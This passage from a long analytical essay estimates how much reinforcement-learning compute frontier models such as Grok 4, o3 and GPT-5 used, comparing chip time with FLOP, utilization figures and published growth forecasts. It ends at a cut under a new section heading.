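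Together, Ba's claim and the launch page imply that Grok 4 had ten times as much RL as Grok 3 Reasoning and at least ten times as much as any other model. If so, no other model had more RL than Grok 3 Reasoning, including o3, which OpenAI released two months after Grok 3 and presented as a tenfold step in its own scaling. That would be surprising, though not impossible given xAI's unusually large cluster. It is also a stronger claim than Ba's remark suggests, which is one more reason to suspect that he was reusing xAI's internal factor of ten with a wider baseline.

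### Musk's later remark about model size

In November 2025, Musk told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, which IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports as double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. Both earlier models would therefore have about 3 trillion, a figure that bears on the white part of the bars. Outsiders guessed lower when Grok 4 launched. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists 1.7 trillion, and Lambert quotes a rumor of 2.4 trillion.

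Equal model size is consistent with the equal pretraining shown on the slide, and makes it less likely that Grok 4's pretraining run was five times larger. But xAI could still have pretrained Grok 4 on five times as many tokens.

Musk's remark also doesn't help with the orange part of the chart, because he described the models' size, and the amount of RL depends on how many attempts xAI had Grok 4 generate and how long they were. Epoch AI, which relied largely on xAI's public statements to estimate the resources used for Grok 4, calls those statements "often vague".

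## Chip time or arithmetic: two meanings of equal compute

xAI's slide draws Grok 4's RL level with its pretraining but gives no unit. The two stages could match in GPU-hours or in FLOP, but hardly in both, because a chip does much less arithmetic per hour when it generates answers than when it pretrains. Vladimir Nesov, the LessWrong hardware analyst, concluded that the parity was "almost certainly" in GPU-time. If he is right, RL occupied xAI's chips for about as long as pretraining did but performed only a fraction of the operations.

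### Why generation leaves a chip's arithmetic idle

To generate a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from its memory and perform about two operations with each. *EfficientRollout* (2026) uses a standard approximation, the roofline model, for how long this takes:

time ≈ the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (FLOP ÷ arithmetic rate)

The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the slower activity sets the pace.

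According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, an H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory. Its peak rate on 16-bit numbers is 9.89e14 operations per second, so it can perform about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. But a 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes and needs only two operations, or one per byte. A chip that generates one answer at a time therefore runs at about 0.3 percent of its peak rate.

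Generating many answers at once addresses this problem, because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for the next token of every answer. With 100 answers, the chip performs 100 operations per byte read and reaches about a third of its peak arithmetic speed. It would need about 295 answers to reach the peak. Pretraining avoids the problem because the chip uses each parameter for thousands of tokens every time it reads it.

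*An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured the effect on a single H100. One audio model used 0.096 percent of the chip's peak arithmetic throughput with a simple sequential program and 9.95 percent with batching. Batching made generation about a hundred times faster, but about 90 percent of the chip's arithmetic capacity was still unused.

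Large reasoning models make it harder to run big batches. For every answer in progress, the chips store intermediate results for all the earlier tokens. The chips must read these results separately for each answer, and long answers leave less memory for others.

Grok 4 is also a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its parameters. If each token used an eighth of them, each parameter would serve only an eighth of the batch, and the chips would need about 2,400 simultaneous answers instead of 295.

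Nesov emphasizes a further problem, that the model may not fit on one server. At the 3 trillion parameters Musk's remark implies, Grok 4 would take up 3 terabytes even at one byte per parameter. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the parameters alone would fill nearly five servers. The links between servers are much slower than those inside them, so chips spend longer waiting for data.

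Finally, the batch shrinks as the shorter answers finish, which *History Rhymes* (2025) describes as a major source of idle chips.

### Token prices as a measure of the gap

These mechanisms explain why utilization falls in RL but not how far it fell at xAI. Nesov estimated the drop from xAI's prices for Grok 4, which are $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The model processes input tokens in parallel, much as in pretraining, and generates output tokens one at a time, as in RL. Input and output tokens take about the same arithmetic each, but the seller pays for chip time. The 1:5 price ratio might therefore mean that generation gets a fifth as much arithmetic from the same chip time.

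A uniform profit margin doesn't affect the proxy, because it cancels out of the ratio. If xAI charged double its costs for both kinds of token, the ratio would still be five. The proxy fails if the margins differ, and there are signs that they do. Willison lists xAI's later Grok 4 Fast at $0.20 for input and $0.50 for output, a ratio of 1:2.5. That model may be easier to run, but xAI may also have chosen a low output price to attract customers. Several other models have the same 1:5 ratio as Grok 4, which suggests that the ratio is partly a convention.

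The price of repeated input is evidence for the same conclusion. When a prompt begins with text that the model has recently processed, xAI can reuse the stored results and skip most of the arithmetic. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* lists these tokens at $0.75 per million, a quarter of the normal input price. That is a high charge for so little computation, though storing the results also costs money.

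Even a perfect price ratio would describe only generation. An RL run also includes learning from the answers, which takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as generating them. Suppose learning runs at 40 percent utilization, like pretraining, and generation runs at 8 percent. If the model learns from every token it generates, the whole run averages 20 percent, which is half of pretraining's rate rather than a fifth. Generation would have to run at about 2.4 percent to bring the average down to 8 percent.

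Measurements of where the time goes offer a way to check the fivefold gap without prices. If learning is as efficient as pretraining and accounts for three quarters of the arithmetic, then:

gap = 0.75 ÷ learning's share of chip time

| Measurement | Generation's share of time | Gap with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| *EfficientRollout*, average | nearly 70% | about 2.5x |
| *History Rhymes*, code, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 84% | 4.7x |
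| *History Rhymes*, mathematics, answers up to 16,000 tokens | 91% | 8.3x |
| *History Rhymes*, answers up to 32,000 tokens or more | over 95% | over 15x |

A fivefold gap corresponds to a run that spends 85 percent of its time on generation, which is well within the measured range. Nesov's figure is therefore reasonable, even though the price list is weak evidence for it. In a later comment, he used a gap of three to four, which corresponds to 75 to 81 percent.

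The formula leaves out two factors. Developers discard some answers, which adds arithmetic to generation and narrows the gap. Learning in RL may also be less efficient than in pretraining, which would widen the gap.

### What developers have measured

Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and 5 to 20 percent for RL. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are 23 and 10 percent, which differ by a factor of 2.3. With the lower RL range in their appendix, the factor is about 7. Nesov's numbers give a factor between these two, but Denain and Wu's ranges are assumptions too.

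Complete measurements of utilization in RL are rare, and some published percentages cover only the efficient part of a run. *Planner-R1* (2025) explains that verl, a widely used program for RL training, reports utilization only for parameter updates and leaves out generation, the stage that uses the chips' arithmetic capacity least efficiently. Applying that percentage to the chip time of the whole run would greatly overestimate the FLOP.

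*RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) gives enough detail to estimate the compute used in a whole run. The researchers trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding tasks, with 64 chips for learning and 192 for generation. The learning chips ran at 10.5 percent utilization and spent 30 percent of the time waiting for answers. Because long answers delayed the batches, the researchers started more attempts than they needed and discarded 60 percent of them.

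At 10.5 percent of peak, 64 chips do the work of 6.7 chips at full speed. Generating the answers that the model learned from took a third as much arithmetic, equivalent to another 2.2 chips. In total, the 256 chips did about 9 chips' worth of arithmetic, or 3.5 percent of their peak. The figure rises to about 5 percent if the discarded attempts were as long as the others, and falls to about 2.5 percent if the 10.5 percent excludes waiting time and the discarded attempts don't count. Pretraining runs at 20 to 40 percent, which is 4 to 16 times as high.

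This was an experiment with open-source software on a few hundred chips, and a company with its own engineers could do better. xAI reported a sixfold gain in compute efficiency for Grok 4, part of which may have come from better utilization. But the experiment's idle time wasn't unusually high. In another run that Chen and colleagues describe, with the model GLM-5, the training chips were idle 74 percent of the time. *Olmo 3* (2025), on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports 75 percent, with 20 machines generating answers and 8 used for training on them.

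The Olmo developers also report using 5 to 14 times as much compute for generation as for learning. They must mean chip time, since generating a token takes a third as much arithmetic as learning from it. To reach a fivefold ratio in FLOP, they would have had to discard over 90 percent of what the model generated. They publish their methods in full and still use "compute" to mean chip time without saying so, which makes it more plausible that xAI did the same on a slide.

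Pretraining utilization varies as well. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent for steady pretraining of the language model Beam and 18 percent averaged over the run. For midtraining, a later phase on more specialized data and longer texts, the corresponding figures were 13.7 and 7.7 percent. The report gives no equivalent figure for RL, where speed depended on the supply of answers.

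### Grok 4 in FLOP

Nesov assumed that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on 100,000 H100s for three months at 40 percent utilization, with a rounded peak rate of 1e15 operations per second:

100,000 chips × 7.9e6 seconds × 1e15 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 3e26 FLOP

Nesov based the number of chips on Grok 3. The slide shows equal pretraining for the two models, and he reasoned that xAI had no more than 100,000 H100s available for pretraining Grok 3. The same chip time for RL gives about 6e25 FLOP if the gap is fivefold. He later used a three- to fourfold gap and got 9e25 FLOP for RL and about 4e26 FLOP in total.

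Another commenter asked Nesov about a post on X by Trevor Chow, which also put pretraining at about 3e26 FLOP and RL at about 6e25, a fifth as much. The comment gives Chow's result but not how he reached it. If he also started from the price ratio, the agreement is not further evidence, so it is safer not to treat the two estimates as independent.

The time between the launches of Grok 3 and Grok 4, roughly five months, provides a better test. Three months on 100,000 chips is about 219 million GPU-hours. That would take six and a half weeks on all 200,000 of xAI's GPUs, which fits easily between the launches. Equal FLOP with a fivefold gap would take five times as long, about seven and a half months.

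| Reading of the slide | RL compute | RL chip time | Time on 200,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal GPU-hours, fivefold gap | 6e25 FLOP | 219 million hours | 6.5 weeks |
| Equal FLOP, threefold gap | 3e26 FLOP | 657 million hours | 4.5 months |
| Equal FLOP, fivefold gap | 3e26 FLOP | 1.1 billion hours | 7.5 months |

Equal chip time is much more plausible than equal FLOP, though the timeline doesn't quite rule out equal FLOP. xAI could have started RL before it released Grok 3, and its efficiency work could have brought the gap below a factor of three. But to reach equal FLOP, it would still have needed nearly the whole cluster for nearly the whole period, while also running experiments and serving customers.

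### Why Epoch AI's totals differ

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training used about 5e26 FLOP and calls it the largest known run. In a separate analysis, it estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, based on a rental price of about $2 per hour. A second calculation, which adds the depreciation of purchased chips to the cost of electricity, also gives $490 million. Both calculations assume the same run, so their agreement supports the price per hour but not the number of hours.

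Dividing the FLOP by what the chips could have done in that time gives the implied utilization:

5e26 ÷ (246 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89e14 FLOP per second) ≈ 57 percent

That average utilization is high. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs, and an average that includes RL should be lower. If the 246 million hours were split equally between pretraining and RL, and utilization were five times higher in pretraining, pretraining would have to run at 95 percent of the chips' peak to reach that average, which no developer achieves.

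The most likely explanation is the number format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's peak on 8-bit numbers as 1.979e15 operations per second, twice the 16-bit rate. The average is 29 percent of that peak, and pretraining in the two-stage example needs 48 percent, which is ambitious but possible. Epoch AI's database counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a total in FLOP doesn't show which format the estimate is based on.

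Utilization percentages can also obscure the number format. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports the utilization of 8-bit runs relative to the 16-bit peak, which makes the percentage twice as high as it would be against the 8-bit peak.

The number of hours is harder to reconcile with the slide. Two equal stages of three months each on 100,000 chips would take about 440 million chip-hours, not 246 million. Epoch AI says it started from what was known about Grok 3 and assumed xAI had scaled up the training by some factor, which the article doesn't state.

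Epoch AI's other estimates suggest that the factor was small. Its list of models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP puts Grok 3 at 4.6e26, so its total for Grok 4 is only about 9 percent higher. The 246 million hours are 12 percent more than one three-month run on 100,000 chips. If Grok 4's pretraining matched Grok 3's, about 4e25 FLOP and 27 million hours would remain for RL. That is about a tenth of pretraining by either measure, so the estimate may not reflect equal RL and pretraining compute in any unit.

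That remainder is too uncertain to use as an estimate of Grok 4's RL compute. Subtracting one large, uncertain number from another magnifies the relative error, and Epoch AI rounds Grok 4's total to one significant digit, 5e26. Even for entries that its database labels "Confident", the 90 percent range extends a factor of three in each direction. For Grok 4, that range would be 1.7e26 to 1.5e27, which is wide enough to include a very large RL stage or none at all.

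It is also unclear whether the total includes Grok 4's RL compute. According to Epoch AI's guide, the database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, and using a pretrained model in a distinct training phase is a sign of fine-tuning. RL fits that description, but the guide also describes the main figure as total training compute, which would include RL.

The disagreement over pretraining has a simpler source, which is the size of the increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3 is about 15 times its estimate of 3e25 FLOP for Grok 2. Nesov thought that xAI's claims of a tenfold increase favored 3e26 FLOP for Grok 3. xAI's researchers had said 10 to 15 times, so the two estimates are at opposite ends of that range. The difference between them, 1.6e26 FLOP, is larger than either of Nesov's figures for the whole RL stage.

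### Claims that hold in either unit

If the slide shows total amounts drawn to scale, Grok 4's RL was far larger than that of the first reasoning models, whichever unit xAI used. If the unit was GPU-hours, Grok 4's RL took 219 million, about 1,500 times the chip time that DeepSeek reported for R1. If the unit was FLOP, it used 6e25, at least 600 times the arithmetic of R1's RL, even by the highest revised estimate for R1.

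The tenfold increase over Grok 3 Reasoning is also fairly safe to read as either chip time or FLOP, because it compares RL with RL, and utilization cancels out of the ratio if it was similar in both runs. If xAI's new infrastructure raised utilization, ten times the chip time would mean more than ten times the FLOP. Longer answers or slower tools could have lowered utilization and brought the FLOP ratio below ten, but the increase would probably still be large.

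Whether Jimmy Ba's claim that Grok 4 used ten times more RL than any other model holds depends more on the unit. The top of the revised range for o3 is 1e25 FLOP, or about 15 million GPU-hours. Compared with that, Grok 4 used nearly 15 times the chip time but only 6 times the arithmetic. Compared with the middle of the range, it used well over ten times as much of both.

Grok 4's total training compute, the measure relevant to laws with thresholds in FLOP, exceeded 1e26 FLOP under every interpretation here. Its growth since Grok 2 is less certain. If pretraining and RL used equal FLOP, the slide's proportions imply a total 20 to 30 times Grok 2's. If they used equal chip time and RL performed a fifth as many FLOP per chip-hour, RL added only a fifth to pretraining compute, and the total was 12 to 18 times Grok 2's. Musk's factor of 100 is too high in either case.

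The claim that RL had caught up with pretraining is true only in chip time, and therefore roughly in cost. xAI could truthfully tell investors that it was spending as much on RL as on pretraining, even though RL still used several times fewer operations.

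## Growth forecasts built on the tenfold step

OpenAI claimed that o3 had ten times o1's training compute, but gave no time span for the increase. In May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI had released o3 four months after o1. That interval turned the ratio into a growth rate of tenfold every few months, which forecasters could extrapolate.

### Josh You's convergence forecast

Josh You's argument runs as follows:

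1. In May 2025, the largest RL runs were somewhere near DeepSeek-R1's, which Epoch AI then put at 6e23 FLOP.
2. RL compute grows tenfold every three to five months.
3. The largest training runs, counting all stages, use somewhat more than 1e26 FLOP.
4. RL cannot use more compute than a developer has for training. Once RL reaches the scale of the largest runs, its growth must slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year.

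Going from 6e23 to 1e26 FLOP is a 167-fold increase, or 2.2 tenfold steps. At three to five months per step, the increase would take about 7 to 11 months, so RL would catch up between December 2025 and April 2026. Josh You's estimate was "perhaps within a year".

He thought progress in reasoning models might slow after that. It could also stall earlier if developers ran out of suitable problems or if the experiments behind each run stayed expensive. But better data and algorithms might have produced most of the gains so far, in which case progress could stay fast even after compute growth slowed.

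The fourth step is the strongest. While RL uses little compute, a developer can scale it up by taking chips from other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives Josh You's estimate that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. If o3's RL took 1.5 million GPU-hours, the rough figure derived earlier from DeepSeek's disclosure, all those GPUs could have done it in three hours. After three tenfold increases, an RL run would occupy all of them for about four months, leaving none for customers, experiments or pretraining.

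### One interval between two models

The evidence for the growth rate is much weaker, because the rate comes from a single pair of models and their release dates. OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024, which gives the four-month interval. But it had already published o1's benchmark scores in September, so some version of the model existed by then. Counting from September, the interval is seven months.

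Release dates also depend on safety testing, product work and what competitors are doing, so the time between two releases can be much shorter or longer than the time between finishing the two models.

A difference of a few months greatly changes the annual growth rate. The table starts from 6e23 FLOP in May 2025. The target stays at 1e26 FLOP in the third column and grows fourfold a year in the fourth, the rate at which Josh You expected total training compute to grow.

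| Months per tenfold step | Growth per year | Months to reach a fixed 1e26 FLOP | Months to reach a growing target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000x | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 1,000x | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | about 250x | 11 | 15 |
| 7 | about 50x | 16 | 24 |

With the seven-month interval and a growing target, RL would catch up only in May 2027.

An error in the starting point affects the forecast less. If the true figure was ten times lower, the forecast is delayed by one step, or three to five months. Josh You also made two errors that roughly cancel. He started near the figure he used for R1, although he thought o3 had ten times as much RL compute as o1, which he considered comparable to R1. DeepSeek's later disclosure showed that this R1 figure was much too high. The middle of the revised range for o3 is about 5e23 FLOP, almost exactly his starting point.

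The date when RL compute matches pretraining compute also depends on whether compute is measured in chip time or FLOP. If RL does a fifth as much arithmetic per chip-hour as pretraining, it must grow another fivefold after matching pretraining in chip time to match it in FLOP. At Josh You's rate, that growth takes another two to three and a half months.

Two months after his forecast, xAI published what looks like a second measurement of the growth rate. On the most likely reading of its launch page, Grok 4 had more than ten times the RL compute of Grok 3 Reasoning, released about five months earlier. This makes the tenfold increase from o1 to o3 look less like a fluke. But these two announcements don't tell us how fast RL compute usually grows, because both companies were enlarging a stage that was still smaller than pretraining, and companies are more likely to announce a tenfold increase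 than a twofold one.

In September 2025, Epoch AI cited "one estimate" that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months and concluded that such growth could not last much more than a year. That rate matches the tenfold step from o1 to o3, so the estimate probably rests on the same observation. Transformer then quoted Epoch AI's conclusion in an article whose author had also copy-edited the Epoch AI piece, so it isn't independent evidence either.

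### Ord on the end of cheap scaling

Ord's argument of October 2025 does not depend on the interval at all. He asks what the next tenfold step would cost. If RL compute is r times pretraining compute, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by:

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL before the step (pretraining = 1) | Total before | Total after | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09x |
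| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8x |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 | 4x |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5x |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2x |

The early tenfold steps add almost nothing to total training compute. Ord calls the step from o1 to o3 a great deal for OpenAI because it gave about the same improvement as tripling reasoning tokens, which would have tripled the cost of every answer. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next step multiplies the total by 5.5 for the same modest improvement, and later steps multiply it by close to ten.

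The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show which row a company is in. Ord placed xAI at parity based on the Grok 4 slide. He guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached parity but were "probably not far off".

The time needed for another tenfold step depends heavily on the guessed ratio of RL to pretraining compute. A company at 0.1 could take the step by increasing its total compute 1.8-fold, which takes about five months if the total grows fourfold a year. At parity, the same step takes about 15 months. Ord allowed for one more step after GPT-5 that would add relatively little to total compute, so he seems to have placed OpenAI nearer 0.1. Yet he also inferred from GPT-5's benchmark results that it had a further tenfold increase over o3. Under his own example of 1 percent for o1 and 10 percent for o3, that increase would put GPT-5 at parity.

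The dispute over xAI's unit matters little here because Ord is concerned with cost, and developers pay for chip time, the unit in which Grok 4's RL most plausibly matched its pretraining. The same tenfold step would increase total FLOP by less. If RL's utilization is a fifth of pretraining's, RL that matches pretraining in chip time performs only 0.2 times as many FLOP. A tenfold increase in RL then raises the total from 1.2 to 3 times pretraining's FLOP, a factor of 2.5.

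Ord also estimates that RL compute had grown something like a millionfold by October 2025, while total training cost had at most doubled. This count appears to start at the first dot on the o1 curve, an early stage of training that OpenAI never released as a product. Ord's 10,000-fold increase runs from that dot to the finished o3, which leaves another hundredfold for later models. Measured from the finished o1, the growth by October 2025 is a thousandfold.

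The claim that cost at most doubled also compares RL with the same model's pretraining, which had grown too. Nesov estimates that Grok 4's pretraining used 3e26 FLOP, about 30 times the 1e25 that Ord assumes for leading models. An RL run the size of Grok 4's would have been several times larger than a pretraining run of 1e25 FLOP.

Ord's most pessimistic estimate is that RL compute would need to grow another millionfold to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. He starts from the fact that each generation used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the last. Two earlier estimates, one by Jones and one by Epoch AI, equate a hundredfold increase in training compute with a thousandfold increase in thinking time. According to the slopes on the o1 chart, RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking time, which means a millionfold increase in RL compute. For Grok 4, he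 calculates, this would require replacing every GPU in xAI's data center with five new data centers of the same size.

Epoch AI's objection to the slope, discussed earlier, would greatly change this number. If better algorithms made a tenfold increase in RL compute as effective as a tenfold increase in thinking time, a thousandfold increase in RL compute would be enough. But if RL and pre-training compute start out equal, even that multiplies total training compute by about 500, which takes four and a half years at fourfold growth a year. Ord's conclusion that RL cannot deliver another such jump cheaply still holds, but the jump would be slow and very expensive rather than "not possible in the foreseeable future".

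### Why GPT-5's total says little about RL

Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released that February. GPT-5 had seemed to offer a test of how far RL had grown, because rapid growth in RL might have made it the largest training run yet.

Epoch AI assumed that GPT-5's RL used between 10 and 200 percent as much compute as its pretraining, and estimated a median total of about 5e25 FLOP. Under that assumption, RL accounts for between 9 percent and two thirds of the total. At the median, RL could therefore be between 4.5e24 and 3.3e25 FLOP.

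This range is wide because outsiders still knew little a year after o1. The total varies much less and is only 2.7 times higher at the top of the range than at the bottom. The estimate depends mostly on pretraining. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute spending puts GPT-4o between 1e25 and 5e25 FLOP. If GPT-5 used the GPT-4o base, as Kourabi and Patel report, the two ranges together give a total between 1.1e25 and 1.5e26 FLOP.

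The comparison with GPT-4.5 is more reliable than the figure for GPT-5 alone. In Epoch AI's cost example, reasoning training cuts the pretraining bill from $200 million to $20 million. The smaller model would need about $180 million of post-training to cost as much as the larger one. That is 900 percent of its pretraining cost, far above the 200 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

The range was an assumption, however, so the total in "GPT-5 used 5e25 FLOP, including RL" isn't evidence of how much of that compute was RL.

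The estimate also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because it estimates OpenAI's spending on research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to the testing burden, a lack of post-training data and pressure from competitors. Transformer also cites the constraint on chips. If OpenAI had kept to the usual hundredfold increase between generations, GPT-5's pretraining would have taken 1e27 FLOP. Josh You estimated that this would have occupied about half of the company's GPUs for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible".

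Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

### Later statements about RL's share

Cursor has disclosed more than most developers. It released Composer 1.5, a coding model, in February 2026. TestingCatalog's *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks* (2026) describes "a substantial increase in reinforcement learning scale", a phrase that doesn't give the size of the increase. The web agency Digital Applied reports that Cursor scaled RL 20 times further than for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model.

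The second part of that report is more informative than the multiplier because it compares two stages of the same model. If the factor of 20 refers to compute and nearly all the post-training was RL, the two parts together imply that Composer 1's RL used at least about 5 percent as much compute as pretraining. If "20 times further" refers to training steps, the report doesn't establish a minimum for Composer 1's RL compute, since later steps may have involved longer answers.

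Cursor's product page, *Composer*, states that 85 percent of the compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went into "additional training and RL". The other 15 percent went into Kimi K2 and K2.5, the open models from the Chinese developer Moonshot on which Cursor built Composer 2.5. Cursor therefore used about 5.7 times as much compute as Moonshot did.

Cursor's 85 percent is the share of the work it did itself, which includes other training as well as RL. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), on the previous version, reports that before RL, Cursor continued pretraining the same base on mostly code, extended the model to longer texts and fine-tuned it briefly on coding tasks. If Composer 2.5's 85 percent has a similar mix, RL exceeded all the other training combined only if it took more than 50 of those 85 points.

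Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives two more multipliers. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2, but a number of tasks can't be converted into compute. Cursor also plans to use "10x more total compute" for its next model. The word "total" makes clear that this covers all training compute, whereas OpenAI didn't specify what its multiplier for o3 covered. The baseline is presumably Composer 2.5's compute, and including or excluding Moonshot's share changes it by only 15 percent.

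As with o3, the developer gave only a ratio, and outsiders have tried to estimate the baseline. The X post *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute* (elie, 2026) equates Composer 2.5's compute budget with pretraining a model that uses 200 billion parameters per token on about 56 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, this comes to 6.7e25 FLOP, so ten times that would be about 7e26 FLOP.

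OpenAI's statements about its newer models are less specific. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI explains that it trains its reasoning models "to reason through reinforcement learning", which doesn't indicate how much compute the training uses. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that the labs were "laser focused on scaling compute for RL", a claim that may be accurate but that nobody could check.

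Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to the filing for its stock market listing. Most of this went to research and development, and by the company's estimate less than a third went to serving customers. Research includes both pretraining and RL, so this split sets an upper limit on RL's cost but doesn't separate it from pretraining.

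*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows an outside estimate, from SemiAnalysis, of how OpenAI and Anthropic together divide their compute. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining's share falls from 67 to 7 percent, while the share for post-training and RL rises from 5 to 55 percent. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

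Taken at face value, the estimate means that post-training went from a thirteenth of pretraining compute to nearly eight times pretraining compute. But the estimate covers everything the companies run, including experiments and unreleased models. Epoch AI found that final training runs were already a minority of research compute before this shift. A company could use eight times as much compute for RL as for pretraining overall and still release a model trained with equal amounts of each.

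Some of that compute also isn't used to update a model. Lambert lists the large models that grade answers, the monitoring of the model's reasoning, and tasks that now take hours. In one day of a Microsoft AI training run, the median attempt at a software engineering problem took 93 minutes and 249 turns. OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring at about 20 percent of the compute being monitored. Whether these uses count as RL compute mattered little for o1, which mostly solved problems with checkable answers, but it matters much more now.

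### How the forecasts did

The SemiAnalysis estimate allows a rough check on the growth rate. Post-training's share of compute rose elevenfold in 11 quarters, or about 2.4-fold a year. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts OpenAI's growth in compute spending at threefold a year. If total compute grew three- to fourfold a year, post-training compute grew roughly seven- to tenfold a year.

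The o1-to-o3 rate of tenfold every four months would be a thousandfold a year, so it can't describe the growth of company-wide post-training over the whole period. It could describe a burst in 2025. Reasoning RL must also have grown faster than post-training as a whole, because the 5 percent in early 2024 consisted of older methods such as training on human ratings.

| Forecast | Made by | Result by December 2026 |
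|---|---|---|
| RL reaches the scale of the largest training runs within about a year | Epoch AI, May 2025 | Right for xAI in chip time; unconfirmed in FLOP |
| RL then grows no faster than total compute | Epoch AI, May 2025 | Nearly certain, given a 55 percent share |
| Progress may slow afterward | Epoch AI, May 2025 | No sign of it |
| GPT-6 probably uses more compute than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI, September 2025 | Plausible, unconfirmed |
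| No pretraining run of 1e27 FLOP until 2027 | Josh You, in Transformer, 2025 | Too early to judge |
| Cheap RL scaling ends after about one more tenfold step | Ord, October 2025 | Right about the price |

Josh You's predicted date for RL to match pretraining looks good if we measure compute in chip time. xAI claimed parity two months after his article, earlier than he expected. His FLOP figures are harder to confirm. If RL had reached 1e26 FLOP in early 2026 and then grown fourfold a year, it would have reached about 3e26 by December. But Anthropic puts most of its 2026 Claude models below 1e26 FLOP for all of training, including RL. This doesn't refute his forecast, which was about the largest runs, because Anthropic's statement may leave those out. It does show that RL could catch up with pretraining in many models without reaching the amount he forecast.

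His ceiling on growth held up better because it depends little on the tenfold step. Post-training's share can rise from 55 percent by a factor of 1.8 at most, which would bring it to 100 percent. Any larger increase in post-training compute has to come from more or better chips.

The best hint about GPT-6 is indirect. Cotra and Denain describe a faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026. A return to larger pretraining runs would produce this, but better data could too.

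As for a slowdown, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The data include Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, and the best scores have kept climbing through 2026. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI launched o1, so RL compute can't be the whole explanation. Josh You had allowed for this when he wrote that data and algorithms might matter more than compute.

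Ord was right that the next steps would be expensive, and his guess that other companies were close to parity fits the SemiAnalysis estimate. But he underestimated how much they would spend. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. With budgets growing that fast, post-training compute could rise well past parity while pretraining compute also grew. Pretraining's share fell to about a tenth of its earlier level, but if total compute grew three- to fourfold a year, pretraining compute still rose two- to fivefold.

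## What a checkable statement would contain

The disputes over o1, o3 and Grok 4 come from gaps in what OpenAI and xAI published. Readers should treat these disclosures as informed but not impartial, because the companies know the facts at first hand and have an interest in how their audience reacts.

### Why publish a chart without numbers

Even when a chart has no numbers on its axis, customers can gather from a rising line that the next model will probably be better, and investors can gather that more chips will lead to more progress. Researchers looking for a job can see that the company has compute to work with.

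The numbers would be very useful to rivals, who could work out what each gain in accuracy cost and whether they could afford to copy it. Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. Sometimes it is enough to know that a result is possible. OpenAI revealed that much with the o1 chart but withheld the cost, which may have been very low. The estimate from DeepSeek's GPU-hours puts o1's RL at no more than about $3 million, and a cost that low would be a good reason for secrecy because it would encourage rivals to copy the work.

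SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, deleted a flattering cost figure from its IPO filing. According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, an earlier draft gave the cost of the first two clusters at the company's Colossus II site as $2.7 million per megawatt, roughly a fourfold improvement on the industry benchmark. SpaceX's reason isn't public, but Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, and customers who know a seller's costs can bargain harder.

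A developer can be selective in this way without saying anything false. xAI's equal bars can be true in chip time even if they are false in FLOP, and OpenAI's tenfold increase in RL compute can be true even if o3's whole training run barely grew. Readers can therefore place a fair amount of trust in a narrow claim and still distrust the wider one it suggests. Admissions that don't benefit the developer deserve more trust, as when OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was not the higher-scoring model ARC Prize had tested.

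### From live remarks to outside audits

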